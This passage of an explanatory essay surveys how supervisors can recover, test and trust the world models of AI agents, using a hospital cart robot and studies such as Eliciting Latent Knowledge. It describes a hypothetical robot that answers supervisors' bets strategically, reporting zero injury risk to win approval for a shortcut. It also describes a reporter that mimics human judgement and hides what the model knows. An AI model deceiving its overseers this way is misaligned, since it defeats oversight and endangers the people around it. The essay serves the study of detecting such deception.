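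Suppose the robot always passes through the doorway, the wrong choice loses at least 0.5 points, and the robot's total is within 0.05 points of the best possible. Ignoring the discount on later rewards, their theorem implies that the distributions of the robot's memories in the two buildings must differ by at least 0.8, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

Different memories alone don't give the transition probabilities. Yamin and colleagues show that these probabilities can be decoded approximately if the values of extra one-step goals, such as a goal that scores 1 when the cart goes through, can also be predicted accurately from the memory. Letcher and colleagues use a similar idea to recover models from values.

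To probe such an agent repeatedly, a supervisor therefore has to recreate its history, not just return the cart to the doorway. *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* (Goyal and Yadav, ICML 2026) uses resets for this, which end the episode and start the environment afresh. The supervisor can then repeat the same actions until the same observations recur, and probe the agent again from that point.

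Any agent that is optimal for a rich enough class of goals provably must encode a model of the observation dynamics, meaning the probability of each next observation given the history and the action. This model is enough to predict what the bump sensor will register, but it doesn't necessarily identify what the cart has hit.

Waiting for an exact history to recur is slow. If each step has two equally likely observations, a particular 20-step history turns up about once in a million episodes. Goyal and Yadav therefore accept any history that leads to nearly the same belief state, meaning the probabilities of the possible hidden states given that history. This adds a small, bounded error but exponentially reduces the number of samples needed.

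Resets are easy in a simulator and sometimes possible in software, but they aren't possible in a warehouse, because if a cart hits someone, the injury can't be undone.

### Counting the questions

A world with 20 states and 5 actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 possible transitions. With 50 pushes per question, the supervisor may have to try 50 values of k for each transition, or up to 100,000 choices. At one second per choice, this would take a little over a day.

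Two shortcuts reduce the number of choices needed. In Richens and colleagues' test environment, each combination of state and action had at most five possible outcomes, which leaves 500 transitions. If the supervisor knows which transitions these are, 25,000 choices are enough. A binary search, which halves the range of k at each step, reduces that to about 3,000.

If the supervisor doesn't know which outcomes are possible, it can screen them by asking one extra question per transition: is this outcome more likely than not to occur at least once in 50 attempts? The screen discards any outcome with a probability below about 1.4%, including serious ones such as a cart tipping onto someone once in 1,000 pushes.

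Binary search is safe if the agent's failure rate stays below 1 on every question. It still ends at a pair of neighbouring values where the choice switches, so the original error bound applies. Binary search is unsafe for agents that fail completely at a few goals, as all the agents in the 20-state experiment did. Suppose the robot wrongly chooses "more than 25" on the first question about a cart that sticks with probability 0.3. The search never tests values below 26 again, so it returns 0.51 even if every later answer is right.

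Trying each k in turn doesn't fully solve this, because the original algorithm stops at the first switch. If the agent wrongly answered "at most 3", the search would end with an estimate of 0.05. Nayebi's sum is safer, since one wrong answer out of 50 shifts the estimate by only 0.02, but it requires all of the roughly 100,000 choices. Repeating a question doesn't help if the agent is deterministic, because it will give the same wrong answer again.

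None of these reductions is enough for a web browser. A page with 20 checkboxes has about a million states and, with one action per checkbox, about 2 × 10¹³ possible transitions. Even if the supervisor knows that each click changes only one box, about 21 million combinations of state and action remain. A text field that holds ten lower-case letters has about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ possible contents. On a street, ten pedestrians who can each stand in any of 100 places can be arranged in 10²⁰ ways, excluding cars.

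A supervisor could instead recover only the transitions that matter for a decision. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) gives some evidence that partial models can be useful. In a task of arranging blocks on a table, a language model predicted outcomes only for a relevant subset of actions. Planning with this partial model needed fewer simulations and earned more reward than planning with a full model. However, this method used the language model's predictions directly and did not recover them from its choices.

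Richens and colleagues tested their algorithm only on small agents with explicit models, and the extensions by Cifuentes and Nayebi are mathematical. None of this work shows that anyone can recover a world model from the choices of a neural network or a language-model agent. Nayebi suggests lottery bets as a possible method for the most advanced agents, partly because they let a supervisor ask about one prediction at a time without listing the states.

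### What causes what

The examples of the catching wheel and the shifting load showed that a transition function may not determine what causes what within a single step. Richens and colleagues give the example of a state with two variables, X and Y. Almost every transition function for this state is compatible with either X causing Y or Y causing X.

For the cart, let X be whether a wheel catches on the door frame and Y whether the load shifts. Suppose a push has these probabilities:

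| | Load shifts | Load stays in place |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel catches | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Wheel runs clear | 0.07 | 0.63 |

Perhaps the wheel jolts the load when it catches. The wheel then catches 30% of the time, and the load shifts in 80% of those cases and 10% of the others. Or perhaps the load jams the wheel when it shifts. The load then shifts 31% of the time, and the wheel catches in 77% of those cases and 9% of the others. Both explanations produce the same table. But if somebody straps down the load, the wheel still catches 30% of the time under the first explanation and only 9% under the second.

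The difficulty disappears if the robot can strap down loads itself, because the transition function then includes the results of that action. The problem arises when other people or events change the environment.

Richens and Everitt (2024) show in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent's response to such changes can reveal the causes. Suppose a robot watches someone else push carts and predicts whether the wheel will catch. It earns 4 points for correctly predicting a catch and 1 point for correctly predicting a clear run, so it should predict a catch whenever the chance is above 20%. The supervisor then tells it that all loads are strapped down. The robot should keep predicting a catch if catches make loads shift, but switch to predicting a clear run if shifting loads jam the wheel.

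The supervisor can also measure how strong the effect is by varying the fraction of loads that are strapped. In the second case, the robot should switch when the fraction reaches about 47%, which lets the supervisor work out the 9%.

Richens and Everitt prove a general version. For almost all decision tasks of this type, an agent's optimal choices under every such change and every random mixture of changes determine the causes and probabilities of everything that influences its reward. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the errors in the recovered model grow in proportion to the shortfall, and the model may miss weak causal links.

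The conditions are again demanding, since the agent must cope with changes to every relevant variable, including those it can't observe. The proof also covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, so it applies to the robot that predicts but not one that pushes. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to decisions that do affect the environment, and Yamin and colleagues credit Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) with extending it to sequential decisions.

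Nayebi proves that knowing the exact probabilities of each action's outcomes still leaves some causal questions unanswered. Suppose carts stick 30% of the time when a robot pushes them and 10% when it pulls them, and a cart has just stuck after a push. The chance that it would have stuck if pulled could be anything from zero to one third, depending on how often the same faults stop both movements. The transition function doesn't determine this chance, because the robot never pushes and pulls the same cart at the same moment. Some definitions of harm depend on this kind of comparison.

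## Finding out what the agent itself believes

Suppose a robot never tipped a cart in training and now treats tipping as impossible. The true probability is one in 1,000. When the supervisor asks how likely tipping is, the robot answers "about one in 10,000", because its makers trained it to answer from a manual that gives this figure.

People might call any of these numbers part of "the robot's world model". The 0.001 belongs to the true dynamics, which can be inferred from an agent's choices only if the agent is competent. The zero belongs to the robot's subjective model, the probabilities it acts on. The one in 10,000 belongs to its reported model, the answers it gives when asked.

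The difference affects what a supervisor should do. If a robot believes the risk is zero, it needs better information. But more accident records won't improve the answers of a robot that acts on a risk of 0.001 and reports zero, because it already has the information.

A robot's choices often don't show whether it is mistaken or well informed, since both kinds of robot bet on "no tips" for runs of up to 692 pushes. For a run of 1,000 pushes, the mistaken robot still bets on "no tips", which has a 37% chance of being right, although the other bet has a 63% chance. That is a failure rate of about 0.42, so the robot is no longer usefully competent at runs of that length.

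### Competence according to the agent's own model

Richens and colleagues show that a change in the definition of competence makes their recovery algorithm return the agent's subjective model, M, instead of the true dynamics. For every goal ψ up to the given depth, the agent must now satisfy

P_M(π achieves ψ) ≥ (1 − δ) × (the best chance any policy has of achieving ψ, according to M)

P_M is a probability calculated in M, not in the real environment. The failure rate δ now measures only how badly the agent plans with the model it has, so the agent's ignorance of the real environment doesn't raise δ. The error bound stays the same, but it now limits the distance between the recovered model and M.

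Suppose the robot believes that carts stick 50% of the time, when the true figure is 30%. In bets on ten pushes, it first chooses "at most k" at k = 5, so the algorithm returns 0.45 instead of the 0.25 it would return if the robot believed the true figure.

The figure 0.45 describes either the carts or the robot's opinion of them, depending on which assumption the supervisor makes, and the algorithm can't test either assumption. The supervisor can find out which one holds for stuck carts by counting how often carts get stuck, but doing the same for tipping carts means waiting for accidents.

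The new condition is less demanding than Leonard Savage's classic theorem, which requires an agent to rank all its options and obey axioms of rationality that most current systems violate. But the agent must still use a single model, nearly optimally, for every question. It presumably also has to believe the new theorem's assumptions about the environment, such as that it can always get back to the doorway. A supervisor could partly check whether the condition holds by measuring the same transition with both counts and streaks. If the results differ by more than the error bounds allow, no single model explains the agent's choices.

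### Predicting the agent in a new environment

Supervisors want to know an agent's beliefs largely so that they can predict what it will do in untested situations. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how far observers who have seen an agent's decisions, the circumstances and the results can predict what it will do after the environment changes. They assume that the agent chooses whatever is best according to its causal world model. They also assume that this model is grounded, meaning that it correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the environment where the agent was observed.

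The main example is an AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Patients come in five equally common types, and nobody can observe a patient's type.

| Type | Blood pressure | Recovers on A | Recovers on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | good | no | yes |
| 2 | poor | no | yes |
| 3 | poor | yes | no |
| 4 | good | yes | yes |
| 5 | poor | no | no |

Drug B works for 60% of patients and drug A for 40%, so the AI prescribes B. Suppose every patient also takes a second drug that gives them healthy blood pressure. Will the AI still prescribe B?

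Nobody has seen how types 2, 3 and 5 respond to either treatment when their blood pressure is good. In one model that fits all the observations, B would work for types 3 and 5 in that condition and A would work for none of the three, so B would be better by 80% to 20%. In another model that fits equally well, A would work for all three types and B for none, so A would be better by 80% to 40%. The AI's past behaviour is the same under both models.

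The observations do narrow the range. Types 1 and 4 give B a lead of 20 percentage points. The other 60% of patients could shift that lead by up to 60 points either way, so the AI could believe that B's lead is anywhere from −40 to +80 points.

Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable if an observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if only one decision remains. This AI is neither. If more than two thirds of the patients had started with good blood pressure, with the same recovery rates among them, B would have led in every compatible model and the observer could have ruled out A.

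Looser assumptions widen the range. If the AI's predictions can be off by 0.1 (in total variation distance, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are), the lower end falls from −40 to about −55 points. If the AI has learned to pursue a proxy that counts at least 90% of recoveries as successes, the lower end is −64. If nobody knows how the AI's real goal relates to recovery, observing its behaviour doesn't help predict what it will do. The same is true if the AI knows that something about blood pressure has changed but not how.

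A supervisor who has perfectly recovered a robot's model of one warehouse may still be unable to predict what the robot will do once staff start strapping down loads, because the transition function may not determine what causes what. Watching the robot in several environments helps, because each one rules out some of the possible models. But some beliefs stay hidden. For example, no amount of behaviour in the original environment can show whether the AI thinks a patient would have fared differently as a member of another social group.

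### Looking inside the network

A neural network turns its input into an action through layers of intermediate numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a fact, such as whether a person is standing beside the door, from these activations.

Probes can find knowledge that an agent fails to use. As Richens and colleagues acknowledge, an agent with a good model and a poor planner could fail their competence test, and a probe might still find what the agent knows. But researchers have to choose which facts to look for in advance and supply correct labels to train the probe. It can also be unclear whether the knowledge is in the agent or in the probe, which may have learned to work out the answer itself.

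Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) took care to rule out that last possibility in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They studied a model-free agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and a single bad push can make the level unsolvable. They trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. The smallest probes had only 160 parameters, but they did far better than probes given the board directly.

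The decoded arrows formed plans, and the agent revised them as it computed. In one level it started on a short route, found that it was infeasible and formed a longer one. The researchers could steer the agent by altering the plans inside the network. This is strong evidence that the agent uses the information the probes found, at least in this small game.

Results from chess are less encouraging. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 networks to continue chess games and used probes to decode the position on the board. In most of the networks, the decoded position had no causal role in the choice of move. One of their tests searched for positions where the probe would decode the board incorrectly. In a network trained on 16 million human games, about 80% of the illegal moves this test provoked were illegal even on the board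 the probe decoded, so the network made them despite having information that ruled them out.

A probe that reliably detects a person by the door therefore doesn't show that the robot takes the person into account. To find that out, researchers have to change the representation and see whether the behaviour changes too. These probes also decode states and plans, not transition probabilities, so even if one detects the person perfectly, the supervisor doesn't learn whether the robot puts the risk at 0.001 or at zero.

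### Accurate predictions from an incoherent model

The agent may also have no coherent world model, even if nearly all its moves are legal. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a version of Connect 4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which the players keep going until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random and keeps no record of the board makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are almost never full.

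They then trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on turn-by-turn directions between points in Manhattan. Two of their tests cover more than the next turn. The compression test checks whether the network allows the same continuations after two different routes to the same intersection, given the same destination. The distinction test checks whether the continuations it allows from different places differ in the right ways.

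| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the intersection | Compression score | Valid routes with random detours at 10% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | about 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 8% |
| Random walks | about 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 100% |

Without detours, the network trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path 97% of the time. But the street maps that the researchers reconstructed from the networks' routes contained nonexistent flyovers and streets with impossible orientations. This matters for safety because a robot with such a map would perform well on its usual routes and fail when a blocked corridor forced a detour, which is when its supervisors would most need to predict its behavior.

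The chess networks had the same weakness. Those trained on the largest datasets chose legal moves at least 99.75% of the time in ordinary tests. Balogh and Jelasity then had an opponent pick legal moves that made an illegal reply as likely as possible, and most networks made an illegal move in nearly every game. The network trained on 16 million human games held up better when games began with familiar openings, breaking the rules in just under 40% of them, but it did so in 86% of games that began with 60 random legal moves.

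*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested how a network extends what it has learned to a new task. A transformer was trained on simulated planetary orbits until its predictions were almost perfect (R² above 0.9999), then trained further on a small number of gravitational forces. Those few examples should have been enough if it had learned Newton's mechanics, but its force predictions followed a nonsensical law that differed for each sample of solar systems. Networks trained on the board game Othello often reconstructed just enough of the board to work out the legal moves.

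*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces this failure to design choices. The original network had to learn 7,000 separate symbols for each coordinate, and it started with no information that neighbouring symbols meant neighbouring places. When Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise to the training inputs, their transformer learned to fit ellipses. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it learned Newtonian forces. So developers can make a coherent model more likely, although in this case they knew which physical law they hoped to find.

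Language models may not keep a running model of the world. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) tested this with stories about objects in boxes. Probes for the whole arrangement were less than 30% accurate on the non-trivial cases, while probes for the contents of the one box in the question were nearly 90% accurate. The models seem to gather the relevant facts only when the question arrives. What such an agent believes about the warehouse might therefore depend on what somebody has just asked.

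### Eliciting Latent Knowledge

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center examined the idea of training an agent to tell people what it knows. Their example is an AI that guards a diamond in a high-tech vault. Its predictor takes a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's cameras will show. The AI searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people.

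Some of those actions might let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera, so that the video would still appear to show the diamond. To predict that video correctly, the predictor may have had to work out that the thief would place the picture there. In that case it has latent knowledge that the diamond is gone, which the people watching the video lack.

The obvious fix is to add a reporter, a second network that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" People train it on cases where they are confident of the answer. At least two kinds of reporter would do well in this training:

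- A direct translator finds what the predictor has worked out about the diamond and puts it into words.
- A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video, and says that.

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers in every case that people can judge correctly. They differ when the picture is in front of the camera, but nobody can label those cases correctly because nobody can see what happened. Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse, because the human simulator can reproduce them while the direct translator is penalized for answering correctly.

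Christiano, Cotra and Xu proposed remedies and then looked for a plausible situation in which each would fail. One such situation was enough for them to reject a remedy, since they wanted a method that works in the worst case.

One remedy is to penalise complicated reporters, in the hope that reading off an answer is simpler than simulating a person. But the predictor might represent the vault in terms so unlike human concepts that the translation is very long, while a rough model of human judgment is short. Penalising computation time has a similar problem, because the translation could also be slower than the simulation.

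Another remedy is to ask the reporter many related questions and penalise contradictions, but a reporter that simulates a person's answers can be consistent too. Developers could also give the human labellers AI assistants to help them judge harder cases. The reporter may then learn to simulate a labeller with an assistant, and it would be wrong wherever the predictor has relevant information that the labeller and assistant lack.

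These counterexamples don't show that any of the remedies would fail in practice. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) tested whether linear probes could find the correct answers in language models trained to make systematic errors whenever "Bob" appeared in the prompt. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in performance between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train the probe.

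This suggests that a model can keep track of the truth while outputting something else, and that simple methods can often find it. But this problem is easier than the vault, because the researchers knew all the correct answers and had generated the false ones with a simple rule. The work on incoherent models also raises a difficulty that the vault example leaves out, which is that a predictor relying on a patchwork of shortcuts may contain no single fact about the diamond for a reporter to translate.

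### Comparing reports with actions

A supervisor without access to an agent's activations can still check whether the agent's reports explain its decisions. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that works whatever the agent's preferences are. If a reported probability reflects everything the agent knows about an outcome, then also knowing the agent's action should not improve a prediction based on that probability.

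Suppose a robot reports the probability that a cart has a cracked wheel and separately decides whether to use the cart. Mechanics later inspect all the carts. Among those the robot gave a 10% chance of a cracked wheel, they find cracks in 20% of the ones it refused and 2% of the ones it used. The robot's decisions therefore reflected information about the wheels that its reported probabilities left out.

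Yamin and colleagues prove that if a near-rational agent really held the belief it reported, its decisions would not contain information missing from its report. They tested language models on medical diagnosis tasks and found that the models' decisions did contain such information, but the discrepancy was small for the strongest models. Passing this test does not prove honesty, because an agent that reports and acts at random would also pass. Yamin and colleagues therefore also check that actions shift in a consistent direction as the reported probability rises.

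Some gaps between belief and action involve no deception. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares decoded beliefs, reports and actions in one agent, an open-weight OpenAI model that had to fetch a key and open a door in a small grid. In three failures the paper describes, the agent correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction and then walked into the wall.

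Reasoning before acting made the agent's actions more consistent with its decoded beliefs. The average value it lost by acting against those beliefs fell from 0.467 to 0.268, even though a probe located the agent less accurately after reasoning. Both averages depend on a rough estimate of the agent's goals, which predicted only 45% of its actions in new states after reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing.

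*Instrumenting Failure* (2026) found a similar pattern in games with hidden information. On a scale where 0% is chance and 100% is full agreement, the models' actions scored only 5% to 24% for agreement with their own stated beliefs. Agents this inconsistent would have a high failure rate even by the revised definition of competence, so the subjective model recovered from their choices could be very different from what they believe.

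### Agents that answer strategically

Suppose the supervisor will let the robot use a shortcut through a busy ward only if the recovered tipping probability is below 0.0005. The robot knows the risk is 0.001 and wants to use the shortcut. It can choose "no tips" in every bet, as a robot that refuses to injure people would, and the algorithm will return a probability of zero.

By the original definition, this robot is as incompetent as one that really believes carts never tip. But the supervisor never sees it fail, because nobody carries out the bets. Not carrying them out makes the method safe, but it also lets the robot lie without penalty.

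The revised definition doesn't help either. If the robot perfectly imitates one that believes carts never tip, no algorithm that relies only on their choices can tell the two apart. *Math for AI safety* (2026) says that behaviour can reveal an agent's world model if its utility is known, but here the supervisor thinks the robot wants to win the bets, when it wants the short cut.

A supervisor can catch such a robot by carrying out some of the bets. Suppose the robot pretends that carts stick 10% of the time, when they really stick 30% of the time. If it is offered a choice between betting on "at most one stick in ten pushes" and "more than one", it has to choose "at most one" to stay consistent with its claim, and it will lose 85% of the time. An honest robot would choose "more than one" and lose 15% of the time. If the supervisor carries out five of these bets, the liar has a 97% chance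 of losing at least three, and the honest robot has a 3% chance. This takes 50 pushes and harms nobody. Testing the robot's claims about tips would take hundreds of pushes and cause some injuries, and a strategic robot could be honest about everything its supervisor can practically count and lie about the rest.

Checking the robot's answers against each other takes less work. A robot that denies that carts tip should also deny the consequences, such as loads falling on the floor, and a careless liar will contradict itself. But a robot that can plan with a false model can keep its answers consistent, for the same reason that a simulated person can pass the consistency checks applied to a reporter.

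The supervisor can also watch the robot's ordinary work, when it has no reason to think that anyone is measuring its beliefs. If it reports zero risk but always waits until people have moved away from the doorway, its behaviour shows that it believes the risk is higher than it reports. To hide this, it would have to push carts past people and accept the accidents. This test works only if the robot wants to avoid accidents. If it doesn't care whether it hits anyone, it has no reason to wait, and it will behave the same way whether it believes the risk is zero or 0.001.

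Probes don't need the robot's cooperation, so they may be the best hope for that case. A supervisor could train a probe on stuck carts, where counting gives the right answer, include cases in which the robot has lied, and then apply the probe to tipping carts. The experiments with quirky models give some reason to think this could work. But the robot might represent the risk of injury differently from the risk of delay, and without accident data the supervisor would have no correct answers to check the probe against.

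## Training a world model from data and checking its accuracy

A supervisor who can't rely on a robot's choices or reports can instead use records of carts to train a model of how they behave. This takes four steps.

1. Record what the sensors registered, which action the robot took, and what the sensors registered next.
2. Compress the observations. A camera image contains millions of numbers, so an encoder, usually a neural network, turns the history so far into a much shorter list of numbers, the internal state z.
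3. Fit a predictor that takes z and an action a and returns probabilities for what comes next. Developers usually adjust it to minimise the average log loss, −(1/N) Σ log p(what happened next | z, a), over N records. The loss falls as the predictor gives more probability to the outcomes that actually occurred.
4. Test the predictor on held-out data, meaning records that nobody used for training.

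Training a world model from data requires records of the right events, but it doesn't require an agent that is competent at goals thousands of steps deep or any assumption about what an agent wants.

### Which records a model needs

Each record used to train the model has to connect an action with its consequence. Film of carts going through doorways doesn't do this, because it doesn't show what the robot did to move them. In *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2026) call this action-labelled data the scarcest input to world models. Developers can't scrape it from the web, so they have to collect it by running physical machines.

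A large log can still lack the actions that matter. Suppose hospital staff have pushed carts through a doorway a million times, but always waited if someone was standing beside it. The log has no examples of pushing a cart past a person, so a model trained on it has to extrapolate to predict what would happen, and this is the action that worries the supervisor. Wang and colleagues distinguish this problem, which arises when a new policy chooses actions that the old one avoided, from changes in the environment itself, such as a new floor or heavier carts.

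Safety equipment can also corrupt the log. Suppose a robot starts to push a cart, an override stops it because someone has stepped forward, and the log records "push" followed by "nobody hurt". A model trained on this log would predict that pushing carts at people is harmless. To learn the physics, the model must be trained on the action the robot executed, not the one it proposed.

Cleaning the data carries a similar risk, because emergency stops and unstable loads look like outliers but are the best evidence of where the danger starts. Wang and colleagues recommend labelling and keeping rare but physically plausible events, and isolating only records whose source, timing or meaning nobody can verify.

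To predict accidents accurately, a model also needs examples of them, which developers have to get without injuring anyone. They can pool reports of past accidents or stage new ones with dummies. They can also record near misses, which are more common, but this assumes that near misses and injuries have the same causes. ReSim, a driving model, was trained on recordings of expert drivers and on simulated bad driving, some of it hazardous. The accidents such a model predicts are presumably only as realistic as the simulator.

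### Average scores and rare accidents

A model that never predicts that the cart will tip is right for 99.9% of pushes but detects none of the accidents.

Log loss is a better measure than plain accuracy, but it also changes little when a model misjudges a rare outcome. If the true probabilities are 0.699 for getting through, 0.3 for getting stuck and 0.001 for tipping, a model that predicts them exactly has an average log loss of 0.618. A model that puts the tipping risk ten times too low, at 0.0001, and adds the difference to the chance of getting through has a log loss of 0.620. A developer would probably ignore a gap that small, and might accept it if the model predicted stuck carts slightly better.

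A model that gives tipping a probability of exactly zero has infinite log loss if even one tip appears in the test data. But 1,000 held-out pushes may contain no tips, and then the faulty model scores slightly better than the true probabilities would.

Testers therefore have to score accidents separately. They need to know how many accidents the model would have predicted and how many false warnings it would have given. This takes accident records that the developers have kept out of training, so testing competes with training for the same few examples. (The error bound for recovered models is also too loose to be useful for events this rare.)

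### Errors that compound over a rollout

Supervisors usually want to know what will happen over many steps. Suppose that for every state and action, the model's prediction for the next step is within 0.01 of the truth in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event.

Mathematicians can then pair each real run with a simulated one so that, if the two have matched so far, they also match at the next step with a probability of at least 0.99. They match for all H steps with a probability of at least 0.99ᴴ, so the distance between the real and simulated distributions of whole trajectories is at most

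1 − 0.99ᴴ

Over 50 steps, the bound is about 0.39. If the probability of an accident during those steps is 5% under the model, the true probability could be as high as 44%. The table gives the bound for other cases.

| Largest error at each step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.05 |

This is a worst case, and errors often partly cancel out. But the cart model with probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0 reaches it. Its error is only 0.001 per step, yet over 500 pushes it predicts no tips, while the true chance of at least one is 39%.

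In practice the error can also exceed these figures, because training keeps it low only on average and only for situations like those in the log. In a rollout, a small early mistake can lead to a state unlike any in the log, where the next error may be far larger than 0.01.

One response is to keep rollouts short. With an error of 0.01 per step, a five-step rollout is off by at most 0.05. MBPO, a method for training agents with short rollouts, makes this dependence on length explicit. But Wang and colleagues point out that a short rollout leaves out any harm that happens after it ends. If a badly loaded cart tips 20 steps after the robot sets off, a five-step rollout will not include the accident.

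### Model exploitation

Planners make the model's mistakes matter more. They search for actions with good predicted results, so they can choose actions whose results the model overestimates.

Suppose a robot can choose among 100 routes. On 99 of them the chance of an accident is 0.1%, and the model predicts this correctly. The last route crosses a loose floor plate and has a 10% chance of an accident, but the log doesn't cover it and the model predicts zero. The model's average error over all the routes is only 0.1 percentage points. But a planner that minimises predicted risk will choose the route with the loose plate every time, making an accident about 50 times as likely as if it picked a route at random.

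Model exploitation occurs when a controller or planner takes advantage of errors in its world model. An early example is the controller that learned to exploit mistakes in Ha and Schmidhuber's simulation. Small errors are enough to mislead a planner. If 100 plans are equally good and the model's estimates of their value have independent, normally distributed errors, the highest estimate will be too high by 2.5 standard deviations on average. With 1,000 plans the figure is 3.2, so a more thorough search increases the overestimate.

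A test on held-out data can miss a model's weak points, since the people or robots whose actions were recorded were not searching for them. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that a model's one-step likelihood score need not correlate with how well an agent performs when planning with the model. They recommend comparing the model's ranking of candidate plans with an independent judgment of the same plans.

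### Enough for the task, but not for safety

The encoder in step 2 has to discard most of what the sensors register, and what it can safely discard depends on what the model will be used for. Wang and colleagues distinguish task sufficiency from safety sufficiency. Two histories can lead to the same expected reward and still differ in something the robot needs to know to act safely.

Like MuZero's model, an encoder trained only to predict delivery times can leave out the person beside the doorway, and later components can't recover that information from the internal state. Some methods train models to ignore visual distractions. This can make an agent more robust, but details that don't affect the reward may still affect whether someone is injured.

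The same reasoning applies to errors in the predicted probabilities. Wang and colleagues call an error decision-critical if it changes a safety-relevant decision, such as which plans the robot may carry out or which it ranks as safest. Suppose again that getting through scores 1, a stuck cart scores 0 and an injury scores −1,000.

| Model | Through | Stuck | Tips | Largest error | Value of pushing | Decision |
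|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 0.699 | 0.3 | 0.001 | 0 | −0.301 | don't push |
| Model A | 0.6 | 0.399 | 0.001 | 0.099 | −0.4 | don't push |
| Model B | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.001 | +0.7 | push |

Model A's error is 99 times as large as Model B's, but only Model B's error leads to injury. Whether an error is decision-critical depends on the scores and the available plans, so developers can't determine this once for all uses of the model.

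Prediction is also only one place where things can go wrong. Wang and colleagues divide the process into six stages, which for the cart might fail like this:

| Stage | Possible error |
|---|---|
| Data and observations | The log has no pushes past a person, or a camera image arrives two seconds late |
| State and memory | The encoder drops the person, or the memory still contains someone who has left |
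| Dynamics and imagination | The model predicts that the cart will go through when it is about to tip |
| Evaluation and planning | The planner's score leaves out injuries, or the planner ignores a warning that a prediction is unreliable |
| Action and control | The motors respond half a second late |
| Feedback and update | The log records a push that the override stopped, and the next version of the model learns from it |

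Investigators attribute a failure to the earliest stage at which something relevant to safety went wrong. The right repair depends on that stage, because better training data won't help a planner whose score leaves out injuries. The accident rarely shows where the problem started, so investigators need records of what the robot observed, what the model predicted for each option, and what the robot then did.

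### Uncertainty estimates and their limits

If a model can't be accurate everywhere, it helps to know where it is likely to be wrong. Most remedies therefore start by estimating epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing data. More data can reduce it, but can't reduce uncertainty that comes from chance in the environment, such as the result of a fair coin toss.

The most common way to estimate the uncertainty of a world model's predictions is to use an ensemble. Developers train several models, say five, on the same log with different random starting points or different samples of the records, and compare their predictions. The models usually agree where the log has many records and often disagree where it has few.

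Low disagreement doesn't prove that the models are accurate, however. For any set of predictions of the same probability,

average squared error = squared error of the average prediction + spread of the predictions around that average

Disagreement measures only how much the models' predictions differ, so it doesn't reveal errors they all share. Models that have the same design and training data are likely to share errors.

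Suppose each of the five models estimates the tipping risk from 1,000 pushes drawn at random, with repeats, from a log of 1,000. If the log contains one tip, each sample has a 63% chance of including it, so some models will probably predict a small risk and others none. This disagreement is a useful warning. But if the log contains no tips, all five models agree on zero risk, even though this is when the data contain the least information about accidents.

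A simple count does better here. With no tips in 1,000 pushes, the 95% upper limit on the risk is about 0.003, which is high enough to include the true value. But counting works only if the pushes are comparable. A neural network that works from camera images never receives exactly the same input twice, so there is no obvious count to use.

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, carts should stick in about 30% of the cases where it predicts a 30% chance of sticking. Developers can check this on held-out data and adjust the model's probabilities to match the frequencies they observe. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that better calibration can improve planning and exploration.

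If 0.1% of pushes cause tipping, a model that gives every push a tipping risk of 0.001 is perfectly calibrated, but it can't distinguish a push into an empty corridor from a push at a person. Calibration across all plans also doesn't guarantee calibration for the plans a planner selects, since planners tend to select plans whose results the model overrates. Prediction sets, which list enough outcomes to cover a stated share of cases, can also leave out rare accidents. The set "through or stuck" covers 99.9% of pushes, so it meets a 99% target without including tipping.

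Pessimism turns uncertainty into a reason not to act. MOPO, a method for learning from a fixed log, replaces the reward r(s, a) with

r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

where u is the estimated uncertainty about the result of action a in state s, and λ sets how much it counts. A route with no records is no longer attractive just because the model predicts no accidents there, provided that u is large. If the ensemble agrees on the wrong answer, u is small and the penalty does nothing. In some settings, according to research that Wang and colleagues cite, explicit uncertainty estimates were unreliable enough to make agents perform worse.

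In the cart example, pessimism can keep a robot from making safe pushes even when its uncertainty estimate is good. A robot that has no tips in its 1,000 records and uses the upper limit of 0.003 for the probability of tipping values a push at about −2.3, so it correctly refuses. If longer logs still contained no tips, it would keep refusing until it had records of about 4,300 pushes. Even if tipping were impossible, someone else would have to supply those pushes, because the robot collects no new ones while it refuses to push.

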